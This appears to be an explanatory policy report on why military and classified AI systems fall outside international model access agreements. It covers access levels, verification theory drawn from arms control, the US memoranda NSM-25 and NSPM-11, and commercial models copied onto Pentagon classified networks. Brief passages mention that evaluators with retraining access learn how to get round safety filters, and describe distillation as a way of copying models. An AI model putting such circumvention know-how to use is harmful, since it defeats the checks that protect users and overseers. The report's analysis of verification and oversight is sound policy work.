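# Military and Classified AI Systems Left Out of International Model Access Agreements

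## Model access agreements and the systems states keep out of them

Under a model access agreement, a company or government lets another party test or inspect its AI models. That party may be a national testing institute, a foreign government or an inspectorate that answers to many states. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that countries may want to evaluate each other's models, for instance to check that capabilities are advancing slowly. The main difficulties they name are making sure the evaluator has the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and finding tests that work.

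Access arrangements between states are unlikely to cover every AI system a state runs. A national security exclusion is a clause or practice that removes military, defence or intelligence systems from an agreement or law. A civilian-only agreement is an access arrangement that covers commercial or other civilian models but nothing under such an exclusion.

### What an evaluator gets to see

The core of a trained model is its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and modify the model. Researchers grade an evaluator's access by how close it comes to the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. Black-box access means sending the model inputs and reading its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals,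 such as the probabilities behind each word the model produces. White-box access gives evaluators the whole system, including the ability to train the model further.

Papers use "grey-box" and "black-box" differently, and the differences would matter in a treaty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a model's written-out reasoning as grey-box material, whereas Charnock and colleagues sometimes allow it under black-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), on investigations after an accident, uses "grey-box" to mean access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool records, but not to the model's internals. A government might accept one kind of grey-box access and refuse another, since logs and prompts show what its officers have been using the system for.

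Even between companies and friendly evaluators, access is limited. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, it is mostly black-box, depends on the developer's discretion and rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week in 2025.

### Three kinds of excluded system

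*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines military AI systems as those that national military institutions develop, operate or use. That definition is too broad for questions of access, because tests on a civilian model reveal a good deal about some of these systems but nothing about others.

The simplest case is an unchanged commercial model on a classified network, a government network cleared for secret information and separated from the public internet. Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that the US Department of Defense signed agreements with seven companies on 1 May to put their models on such networks. The weights are government-held, meaning they sit on systems a government controls, but they are the same as the public version's, so test results for the public version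 should largely carry over. However, outsiders cannot see how the models are used.

A modified copy is a commercial model that someone has trained further, stripped of refusals or given new tools after the original was evaluated. A model with unchanged weights is also a modified copy if it has a new connection to a targeting database. In March 2026 The Decoder reported a Pentagon plan to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train copies of their models on classified data in accredited data centres. Until then the models could read such data but could not be trained on it. Each such change makes the original test results less reliable, and outsiders cannot tell by how much.

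A state may also train its own model. Such a model has no public version, so tests of commercial models don't apply to it, and outsiders may not know it exists. Scher and Thiergart imagine that states will be involved in the major AI projects of the future. If they are right, the most capable systems could be models of this kind.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

Suppose a government declares five models, and an evaluator tests all five and finds that each passes. The evaluator has confirmed that the declaration is correct, meaning that the models are as the government described them. The evaluator still cannot tell whether the declaration is complete, because the government may have a sixth model that it was obliged to declare.

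The distinction between correctness and completeness comes from nuclear safeguards, the accounting and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out. According to the IAEA's training material, verifying correctness gives assurance that a state has not diverted its declared nuclear material, and verifying completeness gives assurance that it has no undeclared material. The second assurance is much harder to obtain. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* covers the 137 states that had accepted both full inspection agreements and the additional protocol, which widens the agency's access. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. In another 61, it could conclude this only for declared material because its work on undeclared material was still going on.

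*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies the same division to large-scale AI computing. An inspector must show that the declared uses comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. If both are true, every use complies. The logic is sound, but nearly all the difficulty is in showing that there are no undeclared uses.

A national security exclusion limits what the second step can establish. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines undeclared material as material that a state was required to declare but did not, so a declaration is complete if it covers everything the state was required to declare. If an agreement covers only civilian models and the sixth model belongs to the army, the state's list of five is correct and complete. A civilian-only agreement could therefore work exactly as its drafters intended, and the other side could still learn nothing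 about the systems that worry it most.

### Why states keep military models secret

Some of the reasons states keep military systems out of these agreements would apply to any weapon. A rival can learn from a test score what a system can do, and so what to prepare for. Tests also reveal weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can retrain a model and examine its safety filters learn how to get round them, and that leaking this knowledge would help adversaries. For a company, such a leak means misuse and bad publicity, but an army has more to lose because an enemy who knows which inputs mislead a targeting model can try to produce them in the field.

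Other reasons are specific to AI. Training on classified material, as in the plan The Decoder described, would embed surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in the model. Language models can repeat parts of their training data, so even black-box questioning might reveal some of it. The tasks are also sensitive, and prompts and tool records from a military operation would document the operation. The United States reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to help capture the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro and to help with its attack on Iran, according to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*. Fujimoto and Benz add that AI is central to the Pentagon's strategy for linking its forces through faster data analysis, and that this strategy includes integrating nuclear command and control. Governments are very unlikely to give foreign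 testers access to such systems.

Finally, access could lead to theft of the weights. A thief who has the weights has the working model and needs only the chips to run it, whereas someone who steals missile plans must still build the missile. Partial access can also leak information, since researchers have used the probabilities a model returns to work out its size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues think companies can likely manage these risks with controlled interfaces, non-disclosure agreements and escorted visits. That seems fair for evaluators whom a court can reach, but much less convincing for an inspection team that may include people from a rival's intelligence service. Protected computing areas on existing AI chips could let an evaluator run tests without seeing the weights, but Scher and Thiergart warn that these may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

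A state may be as anxious to hide that its systems are behind as to hide that they are ahead. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes this motive in British papers from between the world wars. The Admiralty opposed inspections because some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain had also guaranteed France's security under the Treaty of Locarno, and ministers feared that inspectors would show the French how little the guarantee was worth. A government whose classified models trail the commercial ones, and whose allies believe otherwise, would be in much the same position. Other states can therefore learn very little from a refusal, because leaders and laggards both have reason to refuse.

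### The access that reassures also exposes

Coe and Vaynman set out to explain why states so rarely agree to limit arms when both sides would save money by it. In their model one state can arm in secret, and another watches and may respond with war or with an arms build-up of its own. The first state can open itself to monitoring if it chooses. A deal holds only if secret arming does not pay, which they express as a condition (in slightly simplified notation):

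δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total value the deal saves the two sides, and k is the cost of arming. W is what the cheater could expect from a conflict once armed, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheater stands to lose, weighted by the chance of exposure, and the right side is what it hopes to gain. Better monitoring raises τ and therefore the left side, so no deal can last below some minimum level of monitoring. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

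There is also a maximum level of access that a state can safely give inspectors. Inspectors looking for banned weapons see other things too, and what they see improves their own side's prospects in a war. Past a certain level of openness, the monitoring state does better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. The security requirement is that access stay within this limit. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum access needed to detect violations is below the maximum. If a rival needs a 70 per cent chance of catching a violation, but the inspected state can safely offer only enough access for a 50 per cent chance, no agreement is possible, even if both want one. In the model, a deal is always possible if what inspectors happen to see has no military value.

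How much inspection a state will accept depends on which other secrets are, in Coe and Vaynman's word, "colocated" with the thing being inspected. Their starkest example is Iraq in the 1990s. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had to see them, but he also lived there. The security office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to these sites, and American officials took the obstruction as proof of weapons that no longer existed.

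The negotiation of the 1987 INF Treaty, which abolished intermediate-range missiles, shows how the limit on the access states will accept can change. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. Negotiators reached agreement after narrowing access to one production site, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing anything about the design of permitted missiles. The sensor was a precursor to the information barrier, equipment that shows an inspector only the information both sides have agreed to share.

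Applied to AI, the argument largely explains why an agreement would cover only civilian models. An evaluator can query a company's model through an interface without entering a building, and sees few secrets besides the company's own. A model on a classified network shares that network with the things a state most wants to protect.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later studied why states have managed to control some technologies, even though nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses. They explain the difference with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how much inspection an agreement needs. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, which determines how much else inspectors will see. Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish, since the same plant can enrich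 uranium for a reactor or a bomb, but it is separate enough from the rest of the economy and the armed forces that states could accept intrusive visits. Modern biotechnology is both hard to distinguish and widely integrated, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of verification. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have the same two properties, making it similarly hard to control.

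### How far the comparison with arms control holds

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article for War on the Rocks, applies both accounts to AI and is a little more hopeful. Its test case is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing. Large clusters of AI chips are visible industrial plants that draw power and need cooling, which makes them easier to watch than a fermenter. But one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once, so a monitor checking the size of a training run could learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing and which sites do national security work. Daley therefore asks for "filterability", meaning monitoring channels that separate the answer about compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what the monitors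 collected and kept. He concedes that it remains conjecture whether this can work against a hostile state.

Daley's more original claim is that the problems make each other worse. Better analysis catches more violations but also extracts more secrets from harmless-looking data, so the inspected state releases less. Domestic opponents then cite the remaining uncertainty to demand stricter proof, which requires more intrusive access and further increases the fear of spying. His historical example is the 1963 test ban talks, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. They agreed on a treaty that left out underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive inspection. Leaving military AI out of model access agreements would repeat that solution.

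Daley calls the nuclear analogy "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements rested on states accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and a state that expects a lasting monopoly from winning the AI race has no such reason to hold back. The analogy has other weak points, and several matter more for model access than for the chip monitoring he has in mind.

The most serious obstacle to verification is that a model has no physical signature. Fujimoto and Benz recall that the SS-20 missile, which the INF Treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, and that inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. They find no comparable measurement for AI, and the methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to settle a dispute among experts. The chip clusters Daley discusses can be found and counted, but for the weights themselves, Vaynman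 and Volpe's more pessimistic conclusion seems more accurate.

Coe and Vaynman's formal model also fits AI access agreements less well than their historical analysis does. The model assumes that monitoring can miss a violation but never produces a false positive. AI evaluations can make both errors, as Charnock and colleagues stress, so an honest state could fail a test. The model also concerns deals that limit arms, where the saving S can be enormous. An access agreement may limit nothing and offer only warning or reassurance, so states have less to gain for the risk of exposure.

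Inspectors of military AI have an advantage that nuclear weapons inspectors lacked. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, and warheads had no civilian version for inspectors to examine. Private companies lead in AI, and the military often starts from a product that outsiders have already tested. How useful those tests are to inspectors depends on how much the military version differs from the original.

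### Three questions about any boundary

Anyone assessing an access arrangement or an older inspection regime can start by asking who decides what it excludes and whether an inspector can challenge that decision. The exclusion may come from a treaty clause or a government's own policy, such as the American memorandum NSPM-11. If the inspected state alone decides what counts as military, it can put a model out of inspectors' reach by relabelling it. A right of challenge makes this harder, even if inspectors seldom use it.

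After an inspection, a state can copy a model file from a civilian program to a military one in minutes, and the original stays in place for the next round of tests. It would be hard to move a reactor from the civilian list to the military one without somebody noticing. Data, tools and trained staff can also cross in either direction.

It also matters whether the size of the excluded part is known. An inspector who may not look inside a military programme might still learn how many models it contains or how many chips it runs on. A rival can use such a figure to estimate the worst that the programme could be hiding and plan for it. Without one, if five models test well and a sixth is excluded, the rival cannot tell from the results whether the sixth is a small system for sorting supply requests or the most capable model in the world.

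## United States: the national security memoranda of 2024 and 2026

American presidents instruct the security agencies through memoranda. These bind the agencies but not Congress or other governments, and a later president can cancel them. Joe Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), or NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. Donald Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

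Neither memorandum's public text mentions foreign or international inspection of AI models. The claim that the United States would keep foreign evaluators away from its classified systems is therefore an inference from other clauses, some of which support it much better than others. Biden attached a classified annex to his memorandum, and Trump ordered one for his, so agencies may have unpublished instructions on inspection.

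### Civilian and classified testing under Biden

In NSM-25, Biden made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, the government's main point of contact with AI companies. Commerce, through the institute, was to lead unclassified safety tests of the most capable models before their release, with companies taking part voluntarily. Within 180 days, the institute was to try to test at least two unreleased models. The tests would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously on their own, or automate the development of other models with these abilities.

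The 2024 memorandum assigned classified testing to other agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, had 120 days to develop classified tests of models' ability to support cyberattacks. The Department of Energy, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, was to test for nuclear and radiological risks using secret weapons data, and to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. Biden also wanted technical and legal arrangements for moving companies' models quickly into the department's facilities. Evaluators there would test each model as delivered and, where appropriate, after further training to improve its performance, which comes close to white-box access.

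Agencies planning classified tests for chemical and biological threats had to consider safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for the development of offensive weapons. A secret experiment on whether a model can help design a pathogen resembles an attempt to design one, and secrecy rules out the simplest way to correct another government's mistake, which is to let it inspect the work.

Biden also limited the civilian institute's responsibilities, which did not include evaluating AI systems that the government might itself use for national security. Agencies considering such use, including for intelligence work, would evaluate the systems themselves and send the institute their safety test results within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. This national security exclusion within the American government is among the better evidence in either memorandum for how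 the United States would treat foreign evaluators. If its own civilian testers had no role in examining these systems, foreign testers would be unlikely to get one. However, the division may owe as much to expertise as to secrecy, since the institute knew little about what the military needed from a model.

### International norms and access for allies

The international part of NSM-25 was about norms. Biden gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for promoting shared definitions, expectations and standards for AI. The strategy was to cover work with allies, the United Nations and the G7, and include guidance on engaging with competitors. The memorandum cites the regimes against the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as precedents. The nuclear and chemical regimes rely heavily on inspectors, but Biden's instructions for AI do not include verification. The memorandum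 also endorses a political declaration on the responsible use of military AI.

Biden was willing to go further with allies. His 2024 memorandum gave the Defense Department 150 days to assess whether the United States could develop and use AI jointly with selected partners. The assessment had to list possible countries and "classification-appropriate testing vehicles" for the resulting systems. The memorandum also required agencies to review the barriers to sharing models with allies. Biden's officials could therefore imagine allies helping to test secret military AI that they had helped to build. This counts against reading American policy as a blanket refusal, since how much a foreign government may see depends a great deal on which government it is.

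NSPM-11 has no comparable provisions on norms or joint testing. Its only clause on allies directs the State Department to develop a strategy for sharing American intelligence on threatening foreign AI with them. It therefore provides for briefing allies on foreign models, but not for letting them examine American ones, as Biden's plan might have done. Officials could still arrange wider sharing under other authority.

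### The official reasons for secrecy

NSM-25 gives the fuller explanation. It assumes that foreign states "almost certainly" aim to obtain American AI advances and repurpose them for their own security. It lists research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage as the usual methods, along with "gray-zone methods" such as rules that make a company transfer technology or keep its data in the country.

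The 2024 memorandum gives priority to protecting what it calls critical technical artifacts, meaning information that would substantially lower the cost of recreating, obtaining or using a model's capabilities. Model weights qualify, as do training data and code in some cases. Biden told the committee that screens foreign investment to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to such artifacts or to insights into training techniques. A foreign inspector with white-box access to a model would see much the same information. If a foreign government demanded that access as a condition of doing business, American officials would probably regard the demand as a gray-zone method.

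Two other passages concern information leaking through AI. One warns that models could leak classified training data, which it calls "data spillage". The other notes that AI systems have extracted new insight from redacted and anonymised data, and tells agencies to take this into account when deciding what to declassify. This matters for inspection because a government that admits inspectors to a sensitive place normally covers or blacks out what they should not see. If the inspectors' own AI can reconstruct part of it, the government will black out more or admit fewer people.

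Trump's stated reasons have more to do with winning. NSPM-11 is meant to secure a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), adds that soldiers need AI they can rely on and blames Biden's memorandum for slowing adoption with "ideological mandates". Daley's warning about states that expect a lasting monopoly applies fairly directly to the goal of an "enduring" advantage.

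### The clauses that bear on access

The clause of NSPM-11 with the widest reach concerns theft. In it, Trump gave the security agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks". Distillation means copying a model by training another on its outputs, which takes a great many answers but no access to the weights. Biden had concentrated on protecting weights, training data and code, and the distillation clause extends official concern to the answers. An evaluator with black-box access also sends a model thousands of prompts and keeps the replies. The clause does not rule out foreign testing, because an evaluator's prompts would normally differ from a distiller's in number and choice, and a company can cap the number. But it gives officials grounds to object to even the least intrusive testing,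 including tests of commercial models, which a civilian-only agreement is supposed to cover.

Trump also ordered the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, to give priority to collecting and analysing information on foreign AI. The order covers everything from chips to finished applications, as well as foreign AI policies, where these threaten American security or competitiveness. The public part of NSM-25 was more defensive and directed intelligence officials to get better at spotting foreign threats to American AI.

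That combination supports the inference in two ways. Officials who intend to learn everything they can about Chinese models will expect Chinese inspectors to do the same. Intelligence also gives Washington some of the information it would get from mutual access, without having to admit Chinese inspectors. Neither point is decisive, because American agencies spied on Soviet missiles throughout the Cold War and the United States still accepted Soviet inspectors under the INF Treaty.

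Other clauses of NSPM-11 expand the part of American AI that international access agreements do not reach. Agencies had 90 days to produce a computing plan, including high-security facilities able to run "next-generation AI systems operating at scale" and a test range for national security uses, subject to congressional funding. Biden had also asked agencies to build facilities suited to the most advanced AI. Where a commercial product does not suit an agency's security needs or mission, the agency may use a customised version or develop AI internally. These would be modified copies and state-trained models, but the clause only permits them and is not evidence that any particular model exists.

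Under Trump's memorandum, the agencies had 120 days to start joint exchanges of data and models "accessible across multiple enclaves", meaning separately secured parts of a network. Trump also wanted customised and internally developed technology to be available to all the security agencies where possible. A model obtained by one agency could then spread to several others, each of which might adapt it. Even an inspector who gained access to one agency's copy would not know how many others existed or how they differed.

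A weaker case rests on the clause about testing methods. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, "at appropriate classification levels", to two White House officials, who would review them before publication "where appropriate". Some methods may therefore become public, but if others stay secret, a foreign government will not know what an American system had to do to pass. The work includes "conformity verification", which presumably means checking that a system matches its approved specification. A foreign inspector would need much the same technique to confirm that they had the right model, so research the Pentagon funds for its own purposes could one day be useful in an agreement.

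Finally, Trump told agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block the use of an AI system that soldiers depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause followed a dispute with Anthropic over limits on how the military could use its model. It would conflict with an agreement that let an international body order a model's withdrawal, but it does not stop anyone from examining a system. If civilian evaluators find a dangerous flaw in a commercial model and the company fixes it, the company still needs the government's approval before making a material fix to the military's copy. The two versions may therefore diverge without anyone intending to create a modified copy.

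Ordinary secrecy rules probably do more than any of these clauses to exclude foreign inspectors, who have no American security clearance. The memorandum mainly increases the number and importance of the systems those rules cover. A president could still negotiate an exception, since nothing in the public text forbids it. But a foreign government could not rely on a memorandum that promised access, because presidents can rescind memoranda, as Trump did with Biden's after 19 months.

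### Continuity or change

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, former officials Nguyen and Horowitz reach rather different conclusions about the new memorandum. Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, finds "more continuity than change" beneath the rhetoric. Both Biden and Trump made commanders responsible for how their forces use AI, a principle that experts from both parties have long supported. Trump also ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which officials had already been expecting. Horowitz worries more about whether the administration will follow the memorandum.

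Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, sees a bigger shift and describes the memorandum as an attempt to manage the security agencies' dependence on technology they did not design and cannot replicate. Biden's policy sent the testing of advanced models through a civilian standards body and pressed for international norms, while Trump's brings testing in-house and makes reliability a contract term.

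Horowitz is mostly right about access. Biden had already left the agencies concerned to evaluate national security uses and given classified testing to the NSA and the Department of Energy, so Nguyen draws too sharp a contrast. The losses were in the outward-facing provisions, namely the civilian institute's role, the work on norms and the plans for testing with allies. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that the requirement for several layers of review before an agency uses a system was also lost.

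That last change is close to the main complaint of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) notes that NSM-25 came with a framework that banned some uses of AI, marked others as high-impact and set minimum precautions for them. EPIC objects that Trump's memorandum has no such framework, and that its privacy language refers only to American citizens although the Constitution also protects other residents. EPIC published this criticism four days after the signing. Trump had given officials 90 days to write a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, which could have restored some of the missing rules.

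The framework also mattered to other countries, although EPIC does not discuss them. Biden required the government to publish it as far as the law allowed, so a rival could read which uses the United States had ruled out. He also required agencies to keep an annual inventory of their high-impact AI systems. The inventory went to agency heads and the president's national security adviser, so these officials had a count, but outsiders never learned how large the part excluded from access agreements was. NSPM-11 does not order an inventory and leaves reporting requirements to the new policy.

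The agencies largely decide which systems are treated as secret, and the criteria have become vaguer. NSM-25 covered the intelligence agencies, and other agencies when they used AI in a "national security system", a term defined in federal law. Trump's memorandum applies to a "national security enterprise" made up of the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), the intelligence agencies, and any agency that uses such systems or that "otherwise serve[s] a national security role". The memorandum does not define such a role, and a health agency working on defences against engineered viruses might well qualify. Both memoranda say they create no legal right that anyone can enforce against the government, so an outsider who thought an agency had stretched the category could not use either text to challenge it.

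### The orders around the memorandum

Trump set a deadline of 3 September 2026 for the classified annex, the computing plan, the new governance policy and the directive on autonomous weapons, and 3 October for the security partnerships, the model exchanges and the testing methods. Outsiders would have trouble judging how well agencies had carried out several of these orders, because the annex is secret and officials choose how much of the testing methods to publish.

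Three days before signing the memorandum, Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that extends classified testing to commercial models. It provides for a classified benchmarking process to measure models' capabilities in cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A company may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the company and the government choose together. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create compulsory licensing. The civilian standards agency has only a consulting role, although its institute was the main contact with the companies under Biden.

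A foreign institute could still test the same commercial model, but it might not know the American score or the threshold. The order does not specify whether a friendly foreign institute could be a trusted partner. The stated aim of choosing partners is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, which would not obviously exclude a foreign institute.

On 29 September, Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, and existing rules and contracts are exempt (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). NSPM-11 uses the same statutory definition of AI, so the name change does not alter which systems the memorandum covers. However, the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and advise whether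 it should replace the statutory one. If Congress rewrote the statute, the memorandum's scope could change too.

Trump and six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

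The more important step for access came on 4 October, when Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It is led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition regulator (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The list, as reported, includes no foreign government or international body (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, 2026). By the middle of the month, the force had told AI companies to report incidents and had started work under a 120-day timetable (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

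Under NSPM-11, Clayton is also in charge of collecting intelligence on foreign AI and shares responsibility for the model exchanges and the classified testing methods. A foreign government raising access to American models with the task force would therefore be dealing with the official whose agencies are under orders to collect intelligence on that government's models.

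## Commercial models copied onto American classified networks

Many of the systems that NSPM-11 covers began as commercial products. An American company trains a model and sells access to it, and a copy also goes onto a classified government network. Foreign evaluators may be able to test the public version, but they cannot test the classified copy. How much they can learn about the copy from their tests depends on who holds it and how the holder has changed it.

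### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

One of the better-documented copies is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which works on American nuclear weapons. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory, for researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia to share (*Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, 2025). Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network during 2025, and by late August it was running OpenAI's o3, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Venado's work there was to include research on how plutonium ages and on protection against biological threats.

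Venado spent its first year on open science, such as research on materials and the treatment of disease, although the laboratory had always planned to move it to a secure network. An inspector visiting that year would have found a civilian research machine, one of the 20 fastest in the world. By the following summer, a national security exclusion would have barred inspectors from it. No foreign government had any say in the move.

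A computer needs a model's weights to run it, so a copy of o3's weights must have been on Venado. That copy was government-held, even though a private contractor manages the laboratory for the Department of Energy. In the two announcements, neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos said whether laboratory staff could copy the weights or only run the model, who installed new versions, or whether anyone could train the model further. Staff who can copy the weights could make modified versions without the company's help, whereas encryption might restrict them to running the model as OpenAI delivered it. OpenAI did keep some role in the nuclear security work, promising "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from company researchers with security clearances.

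### The agreements of May 2026

The Pentagon's agreements of 1 May 2026 involved many more companies. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the first announcement that day listed seven, and that Oracle joined a few hours later. The first seven were SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection, a newer, Nvidia-backed company. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's standard for secret data in the cloud, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

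The eight companies in the Pentagon's classified AI work may supply more or fewer than eight models. In DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, describes the group as a mixture of open-source developers, companies with proprietary models, and infrastructure firms such as Microsoft and Amazon. An infrastructure firm may host other companies' models, and one developer may supply several of its own. Open models are the hardest to track because the Pentagon can copy and retrain their published weights without telling anybody.

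Very little else about the agreements is public. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already under contract and others were still settling the details, but the department did not disclose start dates or payments. DefenseScoop could not establish which companies were already authorized to run their models on the classified networks. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to the Defense Secretary that the department had disclosed nothing about the contracts except that they allowed "lawful operational use", and she asked for the full text. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had yet to release a model. If Reflection supplied a model to the Pentagon before releasing it publicly, foreign evaluators would have no public version to test.

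*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, that the news site The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. They concern deals that the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Only one contract in the set, OpenAI's, reflects deployment on classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent contracts.

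The weights could be in several places. Impact Levels are standards for cloud hosting, so a commercial cloud company may well run some of the servers. Anthropic's Claude reached the military through Palantir, a defence software company that hosted it inside secure networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Whether a copy is on a government laboratory's machine or a contractor's cleared server matters little to a foreign inspector, because the American government controls access to both. It matters more to the developer, which may know the contractor well but hardly know the laboratory.

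Nobody outside the American government can therefore reliably say how many models run on these networks, or how many copies of each. A count would also go out of date quickly. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another was simple, although the magazine itself reported that the hardest part is rebuilding everything around the old one. A replacement still has to pass security reviews, which can take months, but those reviews are internal, so outsiders get no warning.

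### What the developer can see and control

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon produced the best public evidence of who controls a copy of a model after delivery. The company wanted its contract to bar the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and in March 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. It argued in part that the company could interfere with Claude while soldiers were relying on it.

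Anthropic replied in an April filing to a federal appeals court in Washington. It argued that after deployment it cannot see how the Pentagon uses the model, control it by technical means or shut it down, and that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (Axios) and *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) give the same account of the filing. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, since the government was accusing it of having too much control. But by the time of a parallel ruling in California in August, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access, and nobody disputed that the company had no such access.

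A developer in this position cannot vouch for the copy to a foreign evaluator. Suppose a British or Chinese institute tests the public Claude and asks Anthropic whether the Pentagon's version is the same. Anthropic can say which version it delivered, but not whether anyone has since trained it further, connected it to a weapons database or copied it to another agency. OpenAI's cleared researchers at Los Alamos may have known more about their model, but secrecy rules would stop them from sharing what they learned there. Only the government that holds the copy can confirm its state, and the evaluator was hoping to check that government's claims.

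Agencies still depend on the developer for new versions, unless they use open weights or train their own models, so a company could in principle make disclosure a condition of sale. The Pentagon's response to Anthropic shows how difficult that would be. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company and began removing Claude. Michael told reporters that by 10 September it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

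The courts have so far split on whether the designation was lawful. The California judge, Rita Lin, found it was unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, ruling under a different statute, upheld the designation. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in the case, describes the reasoning critically. The majority held that a supplier can be a supply chain risk without any hostile intent, and read "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that this would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's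 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

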